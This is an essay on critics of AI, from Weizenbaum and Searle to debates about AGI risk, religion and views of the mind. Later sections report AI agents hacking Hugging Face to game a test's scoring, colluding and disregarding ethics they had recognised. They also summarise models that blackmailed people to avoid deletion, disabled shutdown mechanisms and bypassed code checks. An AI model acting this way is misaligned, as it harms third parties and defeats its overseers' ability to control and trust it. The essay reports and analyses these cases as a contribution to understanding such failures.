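Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the program, but soon after she started using it she asked him to leave the room. He told the story for the rest of his life, according to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*. He concluded that a short time with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The story is weak evidence for delusion, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they do not think the diary is a person. It is better evidence that people will confide in something they know is a machine.

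Some psychiatrists saw ELIZA as a possible treatment. Kenneth Colby of Stanford, until then Weizenbaum's friend and collaborator, wanted to develop computer therapy, and the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined booths where people could have a session for a few dollars. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* reports that Weizenbaum told an interviewer he broke with his colleagues over the claim that ELIZA had therapeutic value. He later called computerized psychiatry "an obscene idea".

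The tendency to read more understanding into a computer's words than is warranted became known as the ELIZA effect. In 1966 Weizenbaum wrote that DOCTOR's users kept a "sense of being heard and understood". Knowing how a system works does not prevent the effect. In September 2023 OpenAI's head of safety wrote that she had felt "heard & warm" after talking to ChatGPT about stress.

### Deciding and choosing

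In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a computer does by applying a procedure to facts, from choosing, which a person does by judging what is worth doing and taking responsibility for it. For example, a program could decide on a four-year prison term from the offense, the defendant's record and the odds that he will offend again. A judge with the same file may wonder whether it is fair to punish a man for crimes he has not committed yet, and whether to show mercy.

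Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these might be correct. He objected that computers would reach these decisions "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). One reason was that a computer does not grow up among people, so its intelligence must be alien to some human concerns. He also objected on grounds of responsibility, having warned in 1972 that when nobody is responsible for a machine's output, nobody can challenge it.

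He also gave a narrower argument. "Since we do not now have any ways of making computers wise," he wrote, people ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. If someone built a wise computer, this argument would no longer hold, but the argument from responsibility would, because a wise machine could still leave a defendant with no person to hold to account.

Weizenbaum proposed two tests, quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, for identifying applications that people should avoid. The first was whether the mere thought of a project ought to disgust a civilized person. His example was connecting an animal's visual system and brain to computers. This test has aged badly, since experiments that linked monkeys' brains to computers led to implants that let paralyzed people type. The second test was whether a project would have irreversible effects that nobody could entirely foresee,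 as he thought speech recognition would. This is a reasonable ground for caution, but the printing press would also have failed the test. Weizenbaum admitted that his judgments had no moral force except on himself.

### Mumford, Arendt, Horkheimer and Berlin

Weizenbaum drew on critics of technology more than on philosophers of mind. The historian Lewis Mumford, who read the whole manuscript, had described the workforce that built the pyramids as a machine with human parts, and thought modern states were building such machines again. Weizenbaum borrowed Hannah Arendt's portrait of the officials who ran the Vietnam War, who prided themselves on being rational and "did not judge; they calculated". Max Horkheimer, a German philosopher who had also fled the Nazis, argued in *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) that modern people use reason only to find efficient means and no longer expect it to judge ends.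 Weizenbaum called this instrumental reason and wrote a chapter against its "imperialism".

Joseph Weizenbaum was born into a Jewish family in Berlin in 1923 and escaped to the United States with his parents at thirteen. He later said that these years had shown him "the miscarriage of the ultimate form of rationality". His daughter Miriam also traces his humanism to his childhood in Europe. Hartree had drawn a different conclusion from Nazism, which he blamed on contempt for human reason. Weizenbaum would answer that he was defending reason against people who reduced it to calculation.

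### McCarthy's review and the reply

John McCarthy, who helped organize the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent". He wrote that using programs as psychotherapists would be moral if it cured people. He also interpreted Weizenbaum as saying that computers could never reason as powerfully as people.

In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum pointed out that he had written the opposite: "I see no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence". On therapy, he answered that a lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and asked what was lost in the process. McCarthy replied in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) that an operation is not a cure if it destroys essential parts of a personality.

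By this point they agreed on more than either admitted, since both would reject a treatment that harmed patients. They still disagreed about whether talking to a machine therapist harms them. Weizenbaum feared that it "necessarily" teaches patients to see themselves as objects. He offered this as part of a moral argument, but it is a claim about patients that researchers can test.

Nobody has tested exactly that, but there is evidence on whether a chatbot can relieve symptoms. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published a randomized trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had designed, with 210 adults. After four weeks, symptoms had fallen by about half on average among participants with depression, much more than among people on a waiting list. Users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. A waiting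 list is an easy comparison to beat, and the researchers did not measure how participants saw themselves. Still, the trial makes it hard to argue that no machine could help.

McCarthy's condition, however, included the usual medical precautions for testing benefits and side effects. Most of the chatbots people confide in have not gone through such testing, so much of this use is unjustified by his standard. Smithsonian magazine cites a 2025 study in which 72 percent of teenagers had tried an AI companion, and reports that parents of teenagers who died by suicide say chatbots encouraged their children's suicidal thoughts.

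McCarthy's strongest point was about the power to call research obscene. He wanted the term defined so that a graduate student could be sure of not being guilty of it, but Weizenbaum never supplied a definition. Weizenbaum was asking scientists to refuse such work voluntarily, not proposing a law. This approach avoids censorship but does not stop colleagues who choose to do the work. McCarthy conceded that science is not the main source of knowledge after Weizenbaum asked how he knew who his father was. He also thought work on a computer therapist was premature.

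Other reviewers were calmer. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, called the book a mosaic of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading". Bruce Buchanan (1976), a Stanford computer scientist, suggested that programs are less dangerous if they can explain their reasoning. That was good advice for the rule-based programs of the time, but it helps less with language models, whose explanations can be false, as when Claude said it had carried the one.

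### Weizenbaum's record on what computers would do

Showing that a machine can do a judge's work would not refute the claim that it should not be a judge. But Weizenbaum also made claims about what machines could do and how people would use them. His main example was speech recognition, which the Pentagon was funding. According to a University of St Andrews lecture slide, he thought such a system might be too expensive even for a large hospital, while the Navy might use it to control ships and others might use it to monitor telephones. The lecturer adds that AI "is out there".

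| Claim | Year | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition may be too expensive even for a large hospital. | 1976 | Wrong. Ordinary phones include it, and many doctors use it to draft their notes. |
| Governments will use speech recognition to listen in on people. | 1976 | Right. In 2015 The Intercept published leaked documents on how the US National Security Agency turned calls into searchable text. |
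| People depend on computer systems that they no longer understand. | 1976 | Right, and truer of neural networks than of the programs he knew. |
| It is absurd to aim for machines that solve the whole range of human problems. | 1983 | Wrong about the ambition. Machines still miss parts of the range, but they also solve problems that had defeated every human expert. |

The last claim comes from his review of Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck's *The Fifth Generation* in The New York Review of Books. It is hard to reconcile with his own 1976 warning against using present ignorance to argue that computers can never do something. In a letter to the editors, McCorduck called him "the Torquemada of computing", after the Spanish inquisitor. He was much better at predicting how institutions would use machines than what the machines would be able to do.

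### Hofstadter's change of mind

Douglas Hofstadter, who gave a well-known definition of the ELIZA effect in 1995, shared Weizenbaum's dismay at shallow programs but not his view of machines. He always thought that a machine could have a mind if its internal patterns were rich enough, but he doubted that this would happen soon or by simple methods.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that could only play chess would beat everyone at it. He thought that a program strong enough to do so would have general intelligence, and might say that chess bored it and it would rather discuss poetry. He made this prediction because he believed that a grandmaster's feel for a position draws on the whole mind, so nobody could engineer it separately. Chess programs soon proved him wrong. After Deep Blue won its first game against Garry Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter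 told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it did not, but he kept the rest of his view of thought.

In June 2022 Hofstadter wrote in *The Economist* about questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3. Asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it gave a time of 18 hours and 33 minutes. Another answer was that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. He called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that the system had no idea that it had no idea.

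The answers Hofstadter cited were real, but they came from a handful of trick questions put to one model. Two years earlier, the researcher Nick Cammarata had found that GPT-3 could often identify nonsense questions if the prompt gave it a way to flag them. People can do this without such a prompt, so Hofstadter had found a genuine weakness. But he was wrong to treat it as a sign of what such networks lacked, because newer models usually reject these questions without special instructions.

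A year later he reversed his forecast. In an interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, posted in June 2023, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse humanity. He changed his mind because progress was fast and because the design surprised him. He had long explained minds by loops in which a system represents itself, but GPT-4 computes each word by passing signals through its layers in one direction. His surprise was a little overdone, since a language model also takes its own earlier words as input when it computes the next, which is a kind of loop. Like the 2022 test, the reversal was one man's impression and not a measurement, but its direction has held up better.

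Douglas Hofstadter's values hardly changed. In July 2023 he described in *The Atlantic* an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice about why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He found it hollow and could not understand why intelligent friends let opaque systems do their thinking. Melanie Mitchell, a former student of his, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that he had already told Google engineers in 2014 that he was terrified machines might match a composer such as Chopin by simple means, which would make the human mind seem shallow.

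This fear depends on the doubtful inference that if a program can compose like Chopin after processing his works, his achievement must have been easy. A good forgery does not show that the original was easy to paint, and the same is true of the program's music. The program also depends on the work of the people it learned from.

### Lanier and Vallor

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft, bases much of his criticism of AI on its dependence on human work. In *There Is No A.I.* (2023), an essay in *The New Yorker*, he proposed treating a language model as a collaboration among the people who wrote its training text rather than as a new creature. He wants "data dignity", a system that would trace an answer to the people who contributed most and might pay them. If someone asked for a film of talking cats in the style of an oil painting, the painters and voice actors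 whose work mattered most would get credit.

This would be fair where a few sources matter, but it is hard to see how it would work for ordinary sentences, which each draw slightly on the work of millions of writers. Lanier made a more durable observation earlier, in *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), where he wrote that when a machine passes the Turing test, nobody can tell whether the machine has become smarter or the person has lowered her standards. Some interrogators took ELIZA for a human being, which suggests he has a point.

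In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who once worked on AI ethics at Google, argues that language models reflect what people have already written, but distort it because some groups wrote far more than others. People who rely on these models may carry old patterns into the future. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring program that had learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men, to mark down any containing the word "women's".

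Vallor draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who thought that human beings have no fixed nature and must continually make themselves. She fears that people will lose practice in moral judgment if they hand it to systems that repeat the past. Her comparison of AI to a mirror fits moral advice better than it fits a system that proves new theorems, since a mirror can only show what is put in front of it. When support for abolishing slavery was still rare in writing, a system that favored the usual opinion would have advised against it. Developers can train a model to weigh arguments instead of counting opinions, but then someone has to judge which arguments are good.

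### Can training give a model human values?

In the usual method of training a model on people's values, human raters see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. A second network learns to give each reply a score, *r*, so that a rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). If A scores two points higher than B, the predicted probability is about 88 percent. These scores then guide reinforcement learning.

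Weizenbaum's subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*, almost exactly describes training a model on human ratings. One rater may prefer a reply because it is true and another because it is comforting, but the score combines both reasons into one number. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues object that preferences do not capture what people value or their reasons for it. They propose that the people a system affects work out standards suited to its social role. Training on ratings also rewards flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it agreed with users too readily.

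The companies could say that they have moved toward Weizenbaum. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude, written largely by the philosopher Amanda Askell, which relies more on cultivating good judgment than on strict rules. It also lists a few things that Claude must never do, such as helping to make biological weapons, so in a sense it includes the refusals he asked scientists to make. People wrote it and gave their reasons in public, which makes it a choice in his sense of the word. His narrower argument concerns computers that nobody knows how to make wise, and it will gradually stop applying if such training produces something like wisdom.

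Weizenbaum could reply that a few people at a company have chosen for everyone else, as Leo XIV complained on Christian grounds in *Magnifica Humanitas*. Other alignment researchers take this objection seriously. Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that a system can serve its operator perfectly and still do harm if the institution using it has bad aims. In *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk, Iason Gabriel and colleagues argue that matching a person's present wishes is not enough, because a long relationship with a chatbot can change what she wants. Weizenbaum had a similar worry about therapy.

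Weizenbaum's case is strongest on responsibility. A model with excellent values still cannot lose its job, apologize to a prisoner's family or stand for reelection, and the better its judgment seems, the more readily people will let it decide for them. That is a reason to keep people answerable for certain decisions, but not a reason to stop training models to behave well. A model that drafts letters or answers medical questions needs good values too, and Weizenbaum offered no other way to instill them.

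It is hard to keep people answerable for decisions they make with a program's advice. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult a program's estimate of whether a defendant would offend again, as long as the estimate did not determine the sentence. A judge can obey that ruling and still follow the program every time. To find out whether judges are deciding for themselves, someone would have to record how often they depart from the program's advice and ask for their reasons.

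## From "it has no mind" to "it is no danger"

Weizenbaum's worries did not depend on machines having minds, since people can hand too much over to a program that understands nothing. John Searle thought that if machines had no minds, there was much less to worry about. In October 2014 he reviewed *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines far more intelligent than people, for The New York Review of Books. He wrote that the prospect of such computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves, is not a real danger".

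### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

Searle's argument extends his Chinese room from understanding to motives:

1. A computer could set out to destroy humanity on its own only if it had a real motive.
2. Only a conscious being has real motives.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. So no computer will set out to destroy humanity on its own.

John Searle agreed that consciousness does not matter for many purposes. If a computer can fly airplanes and win at chess, he asked, "who cares if it is totally nonconscious?" But he thought a malicious superintelligence was different, because its malice would have to be real. He also accepted that a person could program robots to kill every human they recognized, so his argument only excludes harm that a computer chooses.

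The third step rests on Searle's view, close to Ross's, that a computer computes only in the sense that people interpret its electrical changes as computation. In passages that New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017) quotes, he pointed out that an artificial heart pumps blood without any muscle tissue, and allowed that an artificial brain made of another material might be conscious if it duplicated what real brains do. His reassurance therefore covers computers that merely run programs, not every machine people might build.

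The second step depends on what counts as a motive. A sleeping medical student still wants to be a doctor, so a motive can exist while nobody is feeling it. Searle answered that unconscious mental states must be able to become conscious, which means a machine that cannot become conscious has no motives. This use of the word is consistent, but it also means that something without motives can be dangerous, as viruses and floods are.

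The first step is therefore the weak one. Searle considered a computer that somebody programs to kill and a computer that decides to kill for reasons of its own. He left out a computer that does harm while pursuing a harmless goal somebody gave it. A few months later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, replied in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). The reply cites the trading firm Knight Capital, whose defective software lost $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012, though nobody had told it to lose money and it had no wish to.

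Searle's own example also works against him. He argued that Deep Blue did not literally play chess when it beat Kasparov, because playing requires awareness of such things as a threat to one's queen. If a computer can beat the world champion without literally playing, a more capable one could presumably win a war without literally fighting.

### Competent pursuit of a goal

Bostrom had already set consciousness aside with a definition of superintelligence that was "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a footnote he disagreed with Searle about whether a machine could have true intentionality, then added that this seemed irrelevant to the book. According to MIRI, Searle mentions neither passage in his review.

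The computer scientist Stuart Russell's concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A decision is high-quality in this sense if it does well by the measure the designers have specified, which may leave out something people care about. Suppose a factory has 100 units of power to divide between production, *p*, and cleaning its waste water, *w*, so that *p* + *w* = 100. If the program that runs the factory gets a score that depends only on *p*, its best setting is *p* = 100 and *w* = 0. This setting pollutes the river without any malice in the program, because the river's condition does not affect the score.

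A human manager would notice the dead fish and change the score. Russell also argued that a sufficiently capable system would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. Bostrom's example was a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It could always use more computers, and it would calculate fewer digits if someone switched it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that people who fear a takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. He is right that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, but Bostrom's argument requires only that some of the same means are useful for very different goals.

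In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts the Chinese room for the sake of argument and asks what follows. On this view, a chess program has no desires, but it has "z-desires", states that direct its play as desires would. The z comes from philosophers' discussions of zombies, imaginary beings that behave like people but feel nothing. By playing against itself, a program may come to favor putting both rooks on the same file in certain positions, though no programmer told it to. If a program can form that z-desire unsupervised, a superintelligent one could form a z-desire to remove people who are in its way. Häggström remarks that the machine's lack of real desires would be little comfort to those people.

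A defender could repair Searle's argument by claiming that planning very well requires consciousness, so a machine without it would be too incompetent to be dangerous. MIRI admits that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule this out. But this is a claim about what machines can do, and Searle couldn't use it, because the Chinese room assumes that a program can match a person's outward behavior. The claim has also become less plausible as programs have become better at planning.

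Searle wrote in the same review that if the inner processes are wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". He was discussing how to build an artificial brain, where the remark is reasonable, but he was mistaken to reason the same way about danger. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, replied that Searle had this backwards, since the danger lies in what a machine does.

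These replies show that a machine without feelings could be dangerous, but not that actual AI systems would seek resources or get around restrictions. A real system may not plan as consistently as the machine in Bostrom's example. When Searle wrote, there was almost no evidence about whether real systems would behave this way.

### What the agents did in July 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking skill. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, and many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

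Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had managed to communicate with one another and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents could already produce correct answers, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to make a false solution pass. "Expected" here is shorthand for what the agents wrote in their reasoning and then did. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the simplest cheat would have worked without the break-in.

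The investigators also concluded that agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was unethical and outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments for the group. One, thinking it had already failed, reasoned, "Our own utility may be already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agreed to run such an experiment but backed out after deciding that the result would add little.

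This resembles Russell's description more than the rebellion Searle dismissed. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the investigators found no sign of malice. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Ajeya Cotra of METR said the agents barely thought about humans at all. She also said they sought better internet access because it might be useful later, the kind of behavior Bostrom predicted of a machine with almost any goal.

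There are good reasons not to generalize too far from this incident. The investigators did not study how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done anything worse. They relied on AI models, including one that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. The agents also lacked their usual safeguards and were under unusual pressure, so the incident shows what such systems can do but not how often ordinary ones would do it.

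Anthropic disclosed later that month that its models had also gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet. Such an incident is weaker evidence about motives, because a model taking a hacking test may treat a real computer as part of the exercise.

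### Did the agents want anything?

In an essay about the Hugging Face hack, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as a series of "civilizations". The economist Christian Catalini replied that people should stop anthropomorphizing and that "The agents did not want to sacrifice themselves". According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, Patel answered that he saw no value in avoiding words like "intention" when the behavior makes no sense without them. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) objects that such words invite people to imagine motives before anyone has shown that those motives exist.

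That warning is fair, and researchers can act on it through *model forensics*, the study of why a model did something bad. One introduction to the field, *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, treats motivations as simple factors that help explain a model's behavior across many situations. Researchers can test claims about motives in this functional sense without deciding whether the model feels anything. They have often found that the first explanation was wrong.

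| What the model did | First suspicion | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it | A drive to survive | Blackmail fell from 86 to 18 percent without an instruction to consider whether it could go on pursuing its goals. |
| Models solving math problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, despite instructions to allow it | A drive to survive | They were confused about which instruction came first, and stopped when researchers made it clear. |
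| Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results in place of planted text defaming Anthropic | Deceit | It took the planted text for an attack and ignored it, as its training had taught it to. |
| Kimi K2 Thinking got around a check on its code instead of fixing the errors | Laziness | It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, but it did not try to hide what it had done. |

In the last case the suspicion held up. If the model had misunderstood the job, the number of errors should not have mattered. The researchers also asked it what someone else should do in the same situation, and it never advised leaving the errors alone. Although "lazy" is a word for people, describing the model that way correctly predicted how it would behave in new conditions.

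The same post calls a bad action *misalignment* if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and a *mistake* if it did not realize it was causing harm. By this standard the attack on Hugging Face looks like misalignment, since the agents wrote that it was out of bounds. The difference matters because a simple filter may stop a confused model from repeating an error, while a model that is trying to get past the filter will look for another way, whether or not it is conscious.

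Some critics say the agents were only acting out stories about AI. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. This may explain where the behavior came from, but it doesn't protect the people the model blackmails. Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argues in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that if science fiction in the training data becomes self-fulfilling, people should worry more.

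Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, makes a better objection, that talk of autonomy or intent lets OpenAI escape responsibility for neglecting basic precautions. She is right that the company is responsible, but it can be responsible even if the agents pursued goals. The owner of a guard dog is responsible for letting it loose, even though the dog chose whom to bite.

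### The charge that belief in AGI is a religion

Anthropomorphism was a theological charge against people who gave God human features long before critics used it against people who write about chatbots. Other critics apply religious language to AI more directly, arguing that hopes and fears about AGI are a faith, so nobody needs to take the danger seriously.

Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) provides much of the evidence for the comparison. It compares popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, Geraci found a flawed present, a sudden transformation that history is moving toward, and a new world in which people leave their weak bodies for better ones. He also thought such promises helped the field win prestige and funding.

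Kurzweil was asked in a documentary whether God exists and said, "I would say, not yet." Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future to worship a godhead based on AI.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi thought there were believers on both sides. In essays from 2015 and 2016, he called people "Singularitarians" if they expect an artificial superintelligence in the foreseeable future, fear it will dominate humanity, and think preventing this is a main duty of the present generation. He called those who insist that computers can never think because they only manipulate symbols "AItheists". He thought both groups were arguing about the wrong thing. He considered true AI logically possible but utterly implausible, and was more concerned about what people would do with ordinary machines.

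Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the charge more political in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace them to early twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the movements drive the race to build AGI. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, a supporter of eugenics who popularized the word "transhumanism" and wrote *Religion Without Revelation*. Another link is financial, since DeepMind's founders approached Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference on the singularity.

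In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue that people who promise utopia and people who warn of extinction both exaggerate what the technology can do. They say this flatters the companies and draws attention away from existing harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and badly paid data labeling. They recommend ridicule as one response.

The parallel is real, and it should affect how much weight people give to testimony. If many people in San Francisco expect superintelligence because they share a hope of living forever, their number adds little evidence for it. But a resemblance to religion doesn't make a forecast false. A weapon that could burn a whole city in a moment sounded like something from the Book of Revelation, and the physicists who built one in 1945 were right that it would work. Kurzweil, whose writing comes closest to prophecy, expected a machine to pass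 the Turing test around 2029, and models passed a five-minute version in 2025.

History also complicates the claim about origins. Yorick Wilks, a British researcher in computer language processing, argued in a lecture that science fiction had helped revive the idea of superintelligence. But his history of the idea (Wilks, 2019) begins with Turing, an atheist and mathematician, who in 1951 wondered where people would be if a machine thought more intelligently than they did. The TESCREAL label also covers rationalists who are trying to build AGI and others who are campaigning to ban it.

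Gebru and Torres also make an argument that has nothing to do with ancestry. Engineers test a bridge against a specification, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose system is for, so nobody can test it properly. They conclude that developers should build narrower systems. People who fear loss of control could accept all of this argument, and the Hugging Face attack supports it, because nobody had thought to test for such an attack.

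Bender and Hanna claim that warnings distract from present harms. This may be right in some cases, but it is a claim about how much attention people have, and a court or regulator can deal with both. Their dismissal of extinction also relies on describing chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text, which leaves out what happens to the text. When an agent writes a command, a computer carries it out, and the break-in at Hugging Face consisted of such commands.

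The comparison with religion is more persuasive against some beliefs about AI than others. Nobody has come close to uploading a mind, and the idea that intelligence will fill the universe rests on very long chains of reasoning. The belief that people could lose control of AI no longer depends on faith in the same way, because investigators can read records of what AI agents have done.

Mind Matters, the Discovery Institute's website, has published arguments that the mind is not physical and has called predictions that superintelligence will destroy humanity uninformed and irresponsible. This doesn't show that its view of the mind led to its view of the predictions. But a publisher with religious commitments can regard AI forecasters as too credulous, so a religious outlook does not always push people toward Apocalyptic AI.

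### Danger without minds

James Hoskins used the Chinese room to reach a conclusion opposite to Searle's. In his article for evangelical readers, he says a computer could have unlimited intelligence, by which he means only computing power, without being conscious. He thinks this distinction lets Christians who object on theological grounds to the idea of a conscious computer still listen to warnings about AI. His example is the 2010 stock market "flash crash," in which automated trading played a part.

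Pope Leo XIV and Gary Marcus also have low opinions of the machine's mind but are seriously concerned about what it may do. Landgrebe and Smith, by contrast, offer an AI "without fear".

Floridi gave a different reason for concern in a letter to The New York Review of Books, replying to Searle's review of one of his books and one of Bostrom's. He agreed that digital systems cannot think or know anything, but wrote that they outperform people in ever more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster". He explained that people keep adapting the world to suit the machines. A robot vacuum cleaner needs no understanding of furniture if its owner keeps the floor clear. For Floridi, the pressing question about the machines was what such surroundings were "gradually enabling them to achieve". Searle replied at length about the nature of information but did not address this question.

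Floridi's explanation helps make sense of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents. Agents still struggle in an unfamiliar kitchen, but people built computer networks entirely out of things software can read and change, so the attackers did not have to understand the world outside the network. His comparison with a toaster fits these agents less well, because agents that plan for days and divide up the work need much less help from their surroundings than the machines he had in mind.

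The writer Eryk Salvaggio denies that the agents had minds and thinks that calling them "rogue" makes them seem scarier than they are. In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, he calls them a "stochastic flock", echoing Bender's "stochastic parrots", but adds that what they do is "still worth worrying about". About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a single unreleased model. He points out that many copies may notice an error that one would miss, but may also all repeat the same error.

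Patel, whose talk of civilizations Salvaggio rejects, made a similar point to Cotra. Human conspiracies are fragile because the conspirators are different people, and one of them may go to the police. Copies of one model with nearly the same instructions tend to make the same choice, and Patel thought this was partly why none of the agents had alerted a human. He suggested that a model from a different developer would be more likely to report the others.

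## Do beliefs about souls and minds predict beliefs about AI?

Descartes, Searle and Pope Leo XIV all based their doubts about machines on their views of the mind, but famous authors are a poor sample because some became famous for arguing that the two are linked. Most people who believe in souls have never written about computers, so surveys and experiments are better evidence of whether the pattern holds more widely.

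There is good evidence that religious people tend to be dualists, and modest evidence that dualists are more likely to deny that machines have minds. There is almost no evidence that religious belief or dualism affects what people expect machines to be able to do.

### Souls and dualism

*Conceptions about the mind-body problem and their relations to afterlife beliefs* (Riekki, Lindeman and Lipsanen, 2013) reports a web survey of 850 people in which dualism, belief in an afterlife and religiosity were strongly associated.

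*Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) compares people's answers to the same questions about consciousness and digestion, such as whether physical parts are enough to produce each one. Most people treated digestion as physical, which shows that they were not simply reluctant to call things physical, but they were divided about consciousness. The more firmly someone believed in an immortal soul, the less physical they thought consciousness was.

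Dualists among the public will not necessarily doubt machine minds. Riekki and colleagues also measured what they call ontological confusions, such as treating lifeless things as if they had mental properties, and found that these were more common among religious people too. Someone who readily sees a mind in a lifeless thing may also see one in a chatbot. The philosopher Chalmers, a dualist, accepts that machines could be conscious.

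### What philosophers said in 2020

The best data on God, the mind and machines together come from the PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 professional philosophers, 23 percent of those invited, completed in October and November 2020. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 52 percent accepted or leaned toward physicalism, the view that the mind is physical, and 32 percent toward non-physicalism. Only 3 percent thought that any AI system of the time was conscious, and 82 percent rejected the idea. They were much less sure about future systems, with 39 percent thinking that some would be conscious, 27 percent rejecting this, and the rest not committing themselves.

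The survey's organizers also published correlations between answers. A correlation of 1 or −1 means one answer predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means it does not help predict the other.

| Views compared | Correlation | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in God and physicalism about the mind | −0.52 | 1,477 |
| Belief in God and dualism about consciousness | 0.43 | 850 |
| Dualism about consciousness and the view that Searle's Chinese room understands | −0.35 | 691 |
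| Belief that AI can be conscious and the view that a person could survive having a digital copy replace the brain | 0.36 | 768 |
| Specializing in the philosophy of religion and the view that the Chinese room understands | −0.15 | 923 |

Dualists were therefore less likely than others to think that the room understands, as one would expect from the arguments of Ross and Feser. But a correlation of −0.35 accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in answers. Two-thirds of the philosophers said the room does not understand, while only 22 percent leaned toward dualism. Even if every dualist agreed with Searle, who was not a dualist himself, roughly two out of three philosophers on his side would not be dualists.

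The organizers' list of the strongest correlations goes down to 0.35 and does not pair physicalism with belief in conscious AI, so that relationship is probably weaker. This makes sense, because physicalists disagree about machine minds. Searle and Penrose thought the mind was physical and still denied that a program could have a mind. Philosophers who thought AI could be conscious also tended to think a person could survive as a digital copy, and a functionalist has a reason to accept both. Whether someone is a functionalist probably predicts her view of machine minds better than whether she believes in a soul.

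These figures come mostly from philosophers in the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking philosophy departments. The question about consciousness offered no option for followers of Aquinas, and twelve people wrote in "hylomorphism", the name for his view of soul and body. Adjusting for gender, specialty and who chose to answer extra questions lowered the share expecting conscious AI by less than two percentage points, but no adjustment can account for every reason a philosopher might not respond. The answers date from two years before ChatGPT, so the 3 percent figure doesn't reflect views of the systems of 2026.

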